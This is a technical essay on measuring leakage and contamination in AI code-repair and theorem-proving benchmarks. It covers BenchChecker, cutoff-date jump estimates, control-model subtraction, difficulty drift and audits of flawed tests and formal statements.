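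Much of the improvement is still real. On the commercial part, GPT-5 at high effort solved 15.7% of the tasks and Muse Spark 1.1 later solved 51.5%. Training on public code cannot have supplied those answers. Looser limits probably explain some of the 36-point rise, but if they added 16 points, as they did for GPT-5 on the public part, roughly 20 points would remain. Copying from stored history could also have contributed, if the commercial tasks include that history. On the public leaderboard, the best score without a cost cap is also about 20 points higher than GPT-5's.

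The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model on the public part of the benchmark with the same limits and the same agent, which has only a command line. This makes the measurement cleaner by removing differences in agent software, but it doesn't remove differences in what the models saw during training.

### Splitting proof tasks by structure

Researchers who train their own prover can keep test theorems out of its training data. Splitting the theorems at random usually makes the test too easy, because mathematical libraries contain groups of theorems with almost identical proofs. If one theorem in a group is in the training data, the prover can copy its proof for another in the test set.

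*LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) split about 98,000 Mathlib theorems in two ways. One split was random. In the other, every test proof used at least one premise (an earlier theorem or definition) that no training proof had used. The percentages below are the share of test theorems each method proved.

| Method | Random division | Unseen premises |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy`, a fixed search through tactics | 23.8 | 5.3 |
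| GPT-4 | 29.0 | 7.4 |
| ReProver, trained by the researchers | 51.2 | 26.3 |

On the theorems with unseen premises, ReProver's pass rate fell by half. The pass rate of `tidy`, which learns nothing from training data, fell by more than three quarters. These theorems are therefore much harder, so ReProver's drop doesn't measure how much it had gained from similar proofs.

Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, faced a similar problem with APRIL, a dataset for training models to repair broken proofs. They damaged 39,492 correct proofs in ways such as replacing a theorem with a similar one. This produced 260,125 broken proofs, an average of between six and seven per original. All the broken versions of a proof have the same correct answer. Because the test set was small, a random split would have left nearly every test item with another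 version of the same proof in the training data. Wang and colleagues therefore put all versions of each theorem on the same side of the split and gave every theorem the same name.

After training on APRIL, Qwen3-4B, a small general model, repaired 27.4% of the test proofs in one attempt, up from 1.1%. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B repaired 26.8% without training on APRIL. The split kept the test answers out of the APRIL training, but both models may have trained on some of them earlier, because the correct proofs came from three public datasets.

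The same limitation applies to every structural split. LeanDojo's split controlled what ReProver learned from Mathlib, but GPT-4's developers didn't know about it and may have trained on both sides. Structural splits are useful for comparing training methods on a model whose training data the researchers know, but they don't protect against contamination when an evaluator compares finished models from different companies.

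### Finding contaminated tasks with BenchChecker

An evaluator can take an old public set and remove the tasks that a model has probably seen, instead of building a protected set. Wu and colleagues did this on SWE-bench Verified with BenchChecker, a method that doesn't need access to the model's internals.

Its first stage tests whether a repository was in the training data. The program looks for rare words that the repository uses repeatedly in the same context. For instance, `enableTypeCheck` might often follow `getOptions`. The program gives the model the code up to the rare word, collects many answers, and checks whether any of them contains the word. A small language model filters out words that are easy to guess from the preceding code.

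If the model would guess a word correctly with probability *P*₀ without having seen the project, the chance of at least *k* hits in *n* tries is

*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *P*₀^*i* (1 − *P*₀)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

Wu and colleagues found that a *P*₀ of about 0.08 worked best for Python. At that value, a model given 50 tries would get four hits by luck on average, and ten or more only about 0.6% of the time, so ten hits would be strong evidence that the project was in the training data. The full method also gives more weight to words that are rarer and harder to guess.

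The second stage searches the project as it stood at the training cutoff for the reference patch, ignoring comments and formatting, without querying the model. If every part of the patch has a close match, the task counts as contaminated. If the match is unclear, this stage puts the later code into the old version and runs the task's tests.

Wu and colleagues measured BenchChecker's accuracy on three open models trained on The Stack v2, whose contents are known. Given one contaminated and one clean task, BenchChecker ranked the contaminated one as more suspicious about 90% of the time. Older methods based on the model's word probabilities did little better than chance. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchChecker caught 97.9% of the contaminated tasks for StarCoder2 and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones. The test conditions suited BenchChecker, which assumes that training data consists of recent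 repository snapshots, as The Stack v2 does. A company that trains on full commit histories would also have exposed its model to fixes that later disappeared from the code.

In the first stage, 90.3% of the false alarms came from new repositories that reused older code, so the model had already seen much of what was in them. Wu and colleagues found the same problem in RepoBench, a set for code completion, where they tested 580 repositories created after the stated cutoffs of three models. BenchChecker flagged between 68 and 82 of them, depending on the model, while chance would explain at most 29. One flagged repository was a collection of Java teaching projects, and a similar version of one project had been online since 2018. Anyone who builds a fresh set from new repositories should therefore check them for old code.

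In the second stage, 87% of the missed cases were fixes that had appeared in earlier snapshots but were no longer recognisable at the cutoff. The rest were fixes that developers had heavily rewritten.

### Are the remaining tasks harder?

Wu and colleagues report relative drops of 42.5% for 2023 and 5.2% for 2025 after removing suspected tasks, but each figure comes from a single model. The 2023 figure is for GPT-4, and the 2025 figure is for Doubao-Seed, which had the smallest drop of the six models from that year. Those six dropped by about 10% on average, and GPT-5, the newest, dropped by 10.3%.

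These drops would measure memory only if the removed and remaining tasks were equally difficult. They are not, as the longer tasks make up a larger share of what remains. The results by difficulty band make it possible to correct for this, by giving each band the same weight as in the full set:

| Model | All 500 tasks (%) | Remaining tasks (%) | Relative drop (%) | Relative drop with the original mix (%) |
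|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 42.5 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 64.4 | 10.3 | 6 |
| Claude 4 | 76.8 | 70.1 | 8.7 | 4 |
| Doubao-Seed | 78.8 | 74.7 | 5.2 | 2 |

The correction removes roughly half or more of the drop for the three newer models and about a fifth of it for GPT-4. It is probably incomplete, because the bands are wide and the method tends to keep harder tasks. BenchChecker marks a task as contaminated only if every part of its patch survives in the later code. A long patch has more parts that someone might have changed, so its task is more likely to stay in the set, and longer fixes tend to be harder.

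The first stage also makes no difference for SWE-bench Verified, because it found every repository in the training data of every closed model that Wu and colleagues analysed. The second stage therefore decides which tasks to remove. A task counts as clean mainly because developers later rewrote the fixed code, but the original fix was still public for months or years, and a model could have learned it from an older copy.

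The method tends to leave more tasks in the set for models with later cutoffs, because developers have had more time to rewrite old fixes. It left 132 tasks for GPT-4, 149 for GPT-5 and 174 for Claude 4. The newer models may have seen some of the extra tasks, which would make their drops look smaller in comparisons between generations.

The relative scale also exaggerates the trend. GPT-4 lost 9.5 percentage points, while Doubao-Seed lost 4.1. In relative terms, however, GPT-4's failure rate rose by 12% and Doubao-Seed's by 19%, which reverses the order. The evidence suggests that memory helped GPT-4, whose drop remains large after the correction, but it doesn't support a precise claim about how much less the newer models rely on memory.

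An evaluator comparing systems with BenchChecker should score them all on the tasks that remain for every system, since otherwise the systems are scored on different tests. Cleaning has the large practical advantage that it works even for models nobody can run any more, because existing results can be rescored. Wu and colleagues did this for 159 leaderboard entries.

### Choosing between fixed and fresh tasks

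A fixed set is better for tracking progress over several years because its tasks cannot become harder or easier between rounds. Stored results from retired systems also remain useful. These advantages depend on the rest of the test staying the same. Scale Labs' SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard mixes different agents, and some of its older entries had a 50-step limit. In September 2026, Scale also released a revised public part with 642 tasks, which is now the default download. A SWE-Bench Pro score from October may therefore refer to a different set of tasks than one from August.

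Keeping tasks secret makes them harder to check. OpenAI could find the defects in the public part because it could read the tasks. The held-out part came from the same process and may have similar defects, but outsiders cannot look for them. Each test through a company's online service also sends the tasks to that company, so they stay fully private only if evaluators run the models on their own hardware.

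Fixed and fresh task sets differ in when the money is spent as much as in how much is spent. Scale AI bought private code and paid engineers to install each project and check the tests, but it can reuse the task set for years. Li and colleagues found that automated collection costs a few dollars per finished task, but the builder has to repeat it for each generation and rerun the older systems each time.

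A published set becomes less reliable as a test over time, even if no model trains on it. Badertdinov and colleagues point out that developers often tune their agent software on parts of SWE-bench, which can fit the software to the quirks of those tasks. Morph describes a SWE-Bench Pro entry that solved 570 of the 731 public tasks. The person who submitted it asked Scale to withhold the result, partly because seven of the patches had been written after earlier failures on the same tasks. A private set is less exposed to this kind of tuning if its owner limits how often each developer can test and reports only total scores.

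To compare successive generations of systems, an evaluator can combine the two approaches by collecting fresh tasks once, keeping them private and running each new system on them at release. The tasks are newer than the first systems' training data, and keeping them private is meant to stop later systems from training on them. Running each system on a small batch of new tasks as well could reveal a leak, because a system that had seen the private tasks would probably score lower on the new ones. A lower score could also mean that the new tasks were harder.

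## Separating leakage from changes in task difficulty

Suppose a repair system solves 60% of the tasks from before its training cutoff and 45% of those from after it. Leakage could explain the drop, because the system may have memorized some of the older fixes. The newer tasks may also be harder, which is called difficulty drift. The drop may also come from a recency effect, where a system does better on material close to its cutoff even if it has memorized none of the answers. For example, a model trained up to January has seen plenty of code for that winter's library versions, but that training becomes less useful as the libraries change.

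If leakage caused the gap between the two scores, the 60% overstates the system's skill. If the tasks got harder, both scores are accurate but describe different tests. If the cause is a recency effect, the gap reflects a real weakness that users will also notice, since their own problems come from after the cutoff.

### Where difficulty drift comes from

The mix of repositories and fixes changes from month to month. Suppose a system solves 70% of small fixes and 30% of large ones. If small fixes make up three quarters of one month's tasks and half of the next month's, its pass rate falls from 60% to 50%, even though its pass rate on each kind of fix hasn't changed.

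Builders also change their filters, for example when they switch to a new model for judging whether issues are clear. A filter that depends on current systems can change even if nobody edits it. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, chose questions so that the models of August 2026 would score between about 47% and 75%. Seven weeks later, only 29 of the 108 models on the leaderboard scored in that range, and the best scored 91.6%. Applying the same rule with the newest models would produce a harder batch of questions.

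A third cause is that the tasks left to collect are those current tools haven't solved, as in SorryDB once AI has filled the easier proof gaps. Mined repair tasks should be less affected, because when an AI agent fixes a bug, the merged pull request can still be collected.

People who build task sets can check whether the mix of tasks changes over time. *RealClawBench* (2026), which makes tasks from logs of developers working with a coding agent, reran its whole pipeline on a later period. It kept 14.6% of the candidates, compared with 12.9% the first time, and the mix of tasks was similar on four measured properties. Batches that match on every measured property can still differ in difficulty.

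### A drop that leakage cannot explain

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. They used forecasting questions, such as whether a country will enter a recession by a given date. A model gives a probability, and its error is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). To account for question difficulty, they scored each model by how much smaller its error was than that of a crowd of human forecasters.

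One study tested five leading models, each only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after its training cutoff, so no outcome could have been in the training data. It then split each model's questions at the middle date. Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor would normally interpret that pattern as leakage.

When all five models answered questions from the same short period, March to July 2026, the gaps nearly disappeared. GPT-5.5's, for example, fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The gaps had depended mainly on the length of the period the questions covered, and Zhang and Stadie attribute them to the recency effect. The experiment rules out leakage if the stated cutoffs are right, but it doesn't fully separate recency from drift, because the questions may have become harder for models in ways the crowd's forecasts don't reflect.

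### Why scores alone cannot measure leakage

Zhang and Stadie also prove that no number of scores can settle how much leakage there was. In terms of pass rates, let *p* be the system's measured pass rate on tasks from before its cutoff, and *h* the rate it would have reached on them without leakage. The inflation is

*B* = *p* − *h*.

Nobody can observe *h*. If leakage never lowers the pass rate, then *h* lies somewhere between 0 and *p*, so

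0 ≤ *B* ≤ *p*.

If a system's pass rate before the cutoff, *p*, is 60%, the inflation from leakage, *B*, could be anywhere from 0 to 60 points. At one extreme, the system solved every task it passed without using leaked solutions, and its pass rate fell later because the tasks got harder. At the other, it passed only by recalling leaked solutions and would have solved none of the tasks without them. Testing the system on more tasks estimates *p* more precisely but doesn't narrow the range for *B*.

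Few people would believe the upper extreme for a system that solves 45% of tasks it cannot have seen, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how hard the older tasks were. Treating the 15-point drop as the amount of leakage also requires assuming that both sets are equally hard and that there is no recency effect.

A system that scores 60% on both the older and newer tasks may still have benefited from leakage. Leakage could have added 10 points to its score on the older tasks, while the newer tasks happened to be 10 points easier.

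Some outside information has to fill the gap. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources, a known cutoff date and a control system.

### Measuring the jump at the cutoff

Difficulty and background knowledge usually change gradually, whereas leakage should stop at the cutoff. A sudden drop on that date is therefore a sign of leakage. If *p*(*t*) is the pass rate on tasks that appeared *t* days after the cutoff, the jump is

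*J* = *p*(0⁻) − *p*(0⁺),

where 0⁻ means just before the cutoff and 0⁺ just after. To estimate it, an evaluator can fit one trend line to the scores on each side. If the line for the older tasks reaches 58% at the cutoff and the line for the newer ones starts at 52%, the jump is 6 points. The method treats the rest of the decline as drift or recency. Economists use the same technique, under the name regression discontinuity, to study rules that apply from a fixed date or threshold.

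The formula measures leakage only under three assumptions: the evaluator knows the cutoff, the system has seen no tasks from after it, and the pass rate without leakage would have changed smoothly across that date. A change in the task collection rules in the same month would violate the third assumption. As a check, the evaluator can repeat the calculation at dates with no cutoff, where the jump in pass rate should be close to zero. Stated cutoffs are often uncertain by a month or more, so it also makes sense to try nearby dates.

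The result applies only to tasks near the cutoff. A fix published a week before that date has had little time to spread to other sites and into training data, while one from two years earlier may have been copied many times. The jump can therefore be small even when leakage on older tasks is large. Fixes described publicly before the cutoff but merged after it also make the jump smaller.

Zhang and Stadie tested the method by deliberately leaking outcomes into training data. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on the same 95 million tokens, except that news-style articles about the forecasting questions included the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. At the artificial cutoff, the copy trained on the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052, and the other showed a jump of 0.012 that could be chance.

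The true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question, about half the measured jump. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the first copy had learned to favour "no", which made it less accurate on questions after the cutoff, even though those questions had not leaked. Repair and proving have no obvious counterpart to this bias, but leaked fixes could still change how a system handles other tasks from the same projects.

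### Subtracting a control system's change

A control system is a second system whose own cutoff does not fall between the two periods. It attempts the same tasks, and its change in pass rate serves as an estimate of how the target would have changed without leakage:

*B* = (*T*₁ − *T*₂) − (*C*₁ − *C*₂),

where *T* and *C* are the pass rates of the target and the control, and 1 and 2 are the periods before and after the target's cutoff.

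| | Before the cutoff (%) | After the cutoff (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Control | 50 | 41 | 9 |
| Difference | | | 6 |

The target's score fell 15 points and the control's fell 9, so leakage accounts for an estimated 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points from the target's earlier score gives an adjusted score of 54%.

Comparing the target system's drop in pass rate from the earlier tasks to the later ones with a control system's drop can separate leakage from a change in difficulty. This works if the control has seen none of the tasks, the target has seen none of the later ones, and both pass rates would have fallen by the same number of percentage points without leakage. The control need not be as good as the target. If the two periods contain different mixes of tasks, the evaluator should first reweight all four pass rates to the same mix.

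If a control model was trained after all the tasks appeared, its training data may include tasks from before and after the target model's cutoff. It can still help measure the change in the target's score at that cutoff, provided the control's own exposure to the tasks doesn't change suddenly on that date. However, the control may have memorized the same older answers as the target, in which case subtracting its score underestimates the target's leakage.

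The calculation also needs many tasks. With 200 tasks per period and a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' results on the same task, the estimate of 6 points has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 750 tasks per period. Most monthly collections of fresh tasks are much smaller than that.

### How a weak control misleads

An old model is a useful control because it cannot have seen recent tasks, but it may be too weak to show how much harder those tasks are. Suppose there is no leakage, and harder tasks reduce every system's pass rate by 15% of its original value. A target that starts at 60% loses 9 points, while a control that starts at 20% loses 3. The formula then gives a leakage estimate of 6 points, the same as in the previous example.

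Using a much older comparison system causes a similar error. If its knowledge ends years before both periods, it is about equally out of date in each, so its scores hardly show the recency effect. Subtracting its change in score from the target's therefore leaves the target's own recency effect in the result, where it looks like leakage.

Zhang and Stadie showed with the forecasting questions that estimated leakage depends on the control model. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the estimate was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, but changing the control alone nearly tripled the figure.

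The opposite mismatch hides leakage. If the control loses more than the target would have lost honestly, the formula subtracts too much.

An evaluator can check for both problems on tasks that neither system has seen, where the gap between the two systems should stay constant. If the target's lead on these tasks shrinks by one point a month, and the average dates of the two periods are four months apart, the leakage estimate is probably about four points too high. Using several controls also helps, because the spread between their estimates shows how much the result depends on the choice of control.

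### LiveCodeBench, a historical case

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) keeps adding programming contest problems to its set to limit contamination. The problems are neither repair tasks nor proof tasks. A system writes a complete short program, with no repository to search or existing code to repair, and unit tests check it. But every problem has a contest date, which makes the set convenient for studying leakage.

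Zhang and Stadie used the published results for contests from May 2023 to April 2025. Later contests were harder, so they used models with cutoffs in 2025, after all the problems had appeared, as controls. They compared results from the 160 days before and after each target model's assumed cutoff, then subtracted the controls' change from the target's. The table shows the remaining jump in percentage points.

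| Assumed cutoff | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | **9.0** (own cutoff) | 1.7 |
| April 2024 | −5.0 | **9.5** (own cutoff) |
| May 2024 | −4.8 | 6.9 |
| July 2024 | −5.6 | −1.4 |
| September 2024 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| December 2024 | −2.9 | 12.8 |

Only the two jumps at the models' own cutoffs are statistically significant. The larger 12.8-point estimate for Claude is not significant. Its 95% interval extends from −23 to +33 points, and its window runs past the end of the data.

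GPT-4o's result is more reliable than Claude's. It stays between 8.4 and 10.0 points for windows of 100 to 300 days and hardly changes when the researchers compare only problems of similar difficulty. With that adjustment, Claude's jump falls to 7.9 points and could be due to chance.

An older control, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, again gave much larger estimates for GPT-4o, at 14.5 to 16.8 points. This version predates the contests' solutions, but its results from quarter to quarter followed GPT-4o's only loosely, so Zhang and Stadie rejected it as a control.

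They also tried to estimate an overall correction for GPT-4o's older problems by extending the post-cutoff trend backward. The estimate ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 points, depending on the shape of the curve and the length of the period. The jump therefore supports a claim about problems near the cutoff, but not a corrected score for the whole set.

This historical case concerns two models from 2024. The same method found no clear leakage in four newer models with cutoffs in 2024. The estimates for GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 were close to zero, and DeepSeek V3's estimate of 5.1 points could be due to chance. GPT-5's estimate was −11.9 points, which leakage would not normally produce. GPT-5 and its controls more likely responded differently to the change in problems, so the result is weak evidence about whether GPT-5 had seen any of the problems.

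### What may not carry over from forecasting

The proof and the two formulas work for any score with a fixed maximum, including a pass rate. But most of the experiments are about forecasting, so their numbers should not be applied to repair or proving.

With squared-error scoring, even partial memory pays off heavily. A forecaster that moves halfway from its honest estimate to the remembered outcome gets 75% of the benefit of remembering it fully. Pass rates don't behave this way. If a system would solve a task honestly with probability *h*, and reproduces a memorised solution with probability *w*, leakage raises its chance of success by

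*w*(1 − *h*).

A system that remembers the solution half the time (*w* = 0.5) gains half as much as one that always remembers it. The gain is still largest on tasks the system would otherwise fail. It is 40 percentage points on a task the system would solve 20% of the time without remembering, and 5 points on one it would solve 90% of the time. Evaluators who suspect leakage should therefore check the hard tasks first.

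In the planted-leakage experiment, the inflation was similarly concentrated. At the highest exposure, it was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. The experiment used one base model and articles that explicitly stated a yes-or-no outcome, which a model can learn much more easily than a patch across four files or a long Lean proof.

The findings about particular recent models also come from forecasting. GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. The baseline was forecasts that two older OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known, so it could not contain leakage. When Zhang and Stadie instead used models with January 2026 cutoffs as controls, the jump was only 0.034 and could be due to chance. Many of the same outcomes may also have leaked into the training data of those controls.

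Five other comparisons, with Qwen3.5 and four more models, showed no significant positive leakage after subtracting a matched control. The tests could easily have missed inflation smaller than a threshold that ranged from 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model.

Program repair and theorem proving have a close equivalent to those early forecasts. An evaluator can save an older system's answers to tasks that are fresh when it attempts them, then use the results later as a clean baseline for a newer system. This is one of the better reasons to keep every answer from every round.

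### When the decline disappears

The wording of the questions can also affect whether scores drop after a model's cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions from theorems in mathematics and physics papers that appeared between May 2023 and June 2025. Eight models with cutoffs in that period showed no decline after their cutoffs, and on average they scored 2.19 points higher on the questions from later papers.

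The researchers then blanked out important terms in abstracts from 400 of the same papers and had models fill them in. The three models they tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoffs, according to a model that judged the answers. With papers from an earlier benchmark, three other models declined by 3.5 to 5.3 points. All six models did worse after their cutoffs, though the decline was small in the first group.

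GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on LiveCodeBench problems from after their training cutoffs. When a model rewrote 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same code would still solve them, the clear decline disappeared. Difficulty alone does not easily explain this, because later problems that needed harder algorithms should have stayed harder after rewriting. The result fits better with models recognising the original text, although the rewriting may also have evened out differences in how clearly the problems were stated.

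*Test of Time* tests recognition more directly, using a model whose training data is public. For 40 papers in that data, it estimates which of 10,000 training documents most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions, but for only 17.5% of the questions a model wrote.

The absence of a decline in scores therefore does not show that a task set is free of leakage, as *Test of Time* states. A model wrote its questions from papers that may well have been in training data, and the later papers may have produced easier questions. Zhang and Stadie reply that rewriting reduces score inflation by making the answers harder to recall, but that a flat profile alone still proves nothing.

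When the makers of a repair set rewrite the issue descriptions, the new wording may make a system less likely to recall the original report, but the reference patch in the public repository is unchanged. Such a set could show no drop in performance at the training cutoff and still contain tasks whose fixes the system had memorised.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) used another form of the check in *InteractBench*, a set of 322 contest problems in which a program must obtain hidden information by querying a judging program. For each year, they calculated a model's average pass rate on all problems from that year onwards, and looked for a sudden drop as the starting year moved forward. The pass rates for six models changed gradually, which they took as a sign that no single date explained the scores.

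A gradual curve is weak evidence, because averaging over all later years smooths out a sudden drop. Suppose a set has the same number of problems from each of eight years. A system has seen the problems from the first six years and solves 60% of them, but only 50% of those from the last two. Its average is 57.5% over all eight years, 55% over the last four, 53.3% over the last three and 50% over the last two. These averages fall gradually, even though the pass rate drops by 10 points at the cutoff. Separate pass rates for short periods on each side of the cutoff would make the drop easier to see.

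### Rerunning older systems

Evaluators need to account for drift when they compare scores from different dates, as well as when they measure leakage. To compare one system's score from March with another's from October, they have to know whether the tasks changed.

The most direct solution is to run the March system on the October tasks. If it solved 50% of the March tasks and solves 41% of the October tasks under the same conditions, the October tasks are about 9 points harder for that system. Running the newer system on the October tasks too removes differences in task difficulty from the comparison between the two systems.

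Part of those 9 points may come from the older system's knowledge going out of date. Rerunning two older systems with different cutoffs gives some idea of how much. With proof tasks, a newer version of Lean may also put the older system at a disadvantage.

### Keeping shared tasks

If the old system is no longer available, the evaluator can include the same group of tasks in both rounds. Suppose the March system solved 50% of the shared tasks and 50% of the other March tasks. In October, a new system solves 65% of the shared tasks but 55% of the new ones. The shared tasks indicate a 15-point improvement, and the new system's 10-point lower score on the new tasks suggests that they are harder.

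That reading depends on the shared tasks still being unseen. If they have leaked, the 65% is inflated, and the evaluator will overestimate both the improvement and the drift. Keeping the tasks private helps prevent leaks, but they still become less useful as systems approach 100% on them.

Shared tasks can also break when software they depend on changes. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The audit found 28 defects, 12 of which had developed after release. Repairing the set changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 points, although the ranking of the 19 agents stayed much the same. An evaluator who links two rounds through shared tasks should therefore check that the reference solutions still pass in the second round.

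*CodeReviewBench* (2026) compares code review tools using both a collection that updates daily and a fixed set of 50 pull requests. The daily collection shows when a tool's results change, and the fixed set then helps confirm the change. For the 11 tools in both, the rankings by precision had a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean identical order. Fifty tasks can confirm a large change but not a difference of a few points.

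### Fitting a difficulty model

Exam boards have long had to compare students who sat different papers, and one of their methods works for AI systems as well. In its simplest form, item response theory gives each system an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*. The probability that the system solves the task is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *d*)).

A system has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. The ability and difficulty values are the ones that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, so not every system has to attempt every task.

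At least some systems or some tasks still have to appear in both months to link them. If every system and every task in October were new, adding one unit to all the October abilities and difficulties would leave every predicted probability unchanged. Better systems on harder tasks would then fit the data as well as weaker systems on easier ones.

The simple model also assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for all systems. A system that is good at Python and poor at Go doesn't fit that assumption, and neither does leakage. If newer systems have memorised some of the shared tasks, the model will overestimate their ability.

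### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

Some researchers try to estimate a task's difficulty from its text and code. *DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026) defines the difficulty of a repair task as the share of coding agents that fail it, and predicts that share from 151 features, such as the length of the issue, how many functions the reference patch changes, how large the tests are, and how often developers edited the affected files.

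A model that predicts task failure rates was trained on three groups of tasks from SWE-bench and SWE-bench-Live and tested on a fourth, with each group held out in turn. Given two tasks of different difficulty, it picked the harder one 68% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predicted failure rates were off by an average of 12 to 25 percentage points. Its ranking was least accurate on SWE-bench-Live, the only group of newer tasks, where the correlation between predicted and actual order was 0.476.

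That is too imprecise to correct a score on a single task. It may still help with monthly averages, where errors in both directions partly cancel, but a systematic error would remain. *DARE* does not test whether the model can predict month-to-month changes in average difficulty.

The model also needs results from older systems to set its scale. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both running in the same agent software, to adjust the predictions to each new group of tasks. An evaluator who can run those two systems on the new tasks can already measure drift directly. The predictions add detail about individual tasks, but they still depend on older systems that may be retired.

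All the tasks are in Python, and the features depend on a reference patch, so the method would not work for an unfilled gap in a Lean project. The failure rates also come partly from SWE-bench tasks that the agents may have memorised. A leaked task looks easier than it is, so the model may learn to underestimate how hard similar fresh tasks are.

The order of task difficulty on SWE-bench Verified changed little between earlier and later systems, even though later systems solved more tasks. When the researchers split 125 entries into earlier and later submissions, the two halves' difficulty rankings of the 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.921. This supports using shared tasks and difficulty models, at least for systems that attempt the same kind of Python repair.

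Features are also useful without any prediction. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) suggests reporting results separately for four bands of difficulty. An evaluator could do the same with a simple property, such as the size of the fix, and keep each band's weight fixed from month to month. In the earlier example with small and large fixes, a fixed three-to-one weighting would give 60% in both months. Fixed weights correct only for the properties the evaluator has recorded, so the score will still fall if the small fixes themselves become harder.

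## Checking the tests and the formal statements

Choosing tasks by date does not ensure that their tests or formal statements are correct. A bug reported last week can come with a test that rejects correct fixes, and a theorem stated yesterday can leave out half of the problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats contamination and poor tests as separate problems for this reason. A task with strong tests can also have a leaked solution. Fresh tasks may even be less well checked than older ones, since fewer people have had time to find their mistakes.

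### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance is a wrong solution that passes the check. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes one from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. A repair system called CodeStory removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. SymPy then also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The hidden tests included no such point, so the patch passed.

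A false rejection is a correct solution that fails the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from vuls, a security scanner that can list the applications on a Mac. Two systems followed the instructions and wrote code that uses the folder name, `Sample.app`, when the scanner cannot read an application's name. The hidden test required `Sample` because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending, a step the instructions never mentioned.

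In proof tasks, nearly all errors of this kind come from the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes how Aristotle, an AI prover, solved a Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Counting that proof as a solution to the intended problem would be a false acceptance.

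A task from ProverBench, another Lean set, leads to a false rejection. The problem gives the solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)^*n*, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. The source had swapped two letters, so the left side should be *u* + *x*√3. The Lean version also left out the definition of *u*, so the formula would have to hold for every *u* and *n*. With *x* = 1, *y* = *u* = 0 and *n* = 1, it becomes 1 = 2 + √3. A system that can solve the equation still fails the task because the formal statement is false.

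### Tests that are too strict

The most quoted figure comes from OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, in which engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks. These were the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

The 59% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, but a task that a model solves every time is unlikely to have a test that rejects most correct fixes.

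In about 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. The tests for one pylint task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a fix without a function of that name fails before any test runs. In about 26 others, the tests checked for extra features. One SymPy task came from a pull request that fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the system receives a description of only one. The remaining seven had other problems.

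An audit of failures provides little evidence about how often tests accept wrong solutions. Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so most tasks with weak tests would never have entered the sample.

OpenAI ran an automatic filter on the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and it flagged 286. Investigator agents then examined the flagged tasks in detail, and a researcher made the final judgements. This review counted 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the set). Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken and therefore withdrew its recommendation of it. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main defect in 9.4% of the set and the agent review in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

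*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) uses a cheaper method, in which two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judge whether some reasonable correct fix would fail. A task counts as over-strict only if both models flag it. On tasks that human audits or agent results had already settled, the pair caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Across whole sets, the pair flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%). The settled tasks were clear cases, so the models' accuracy on borderline ones is unknown, and the false-alarm rate comes from Verified alone.

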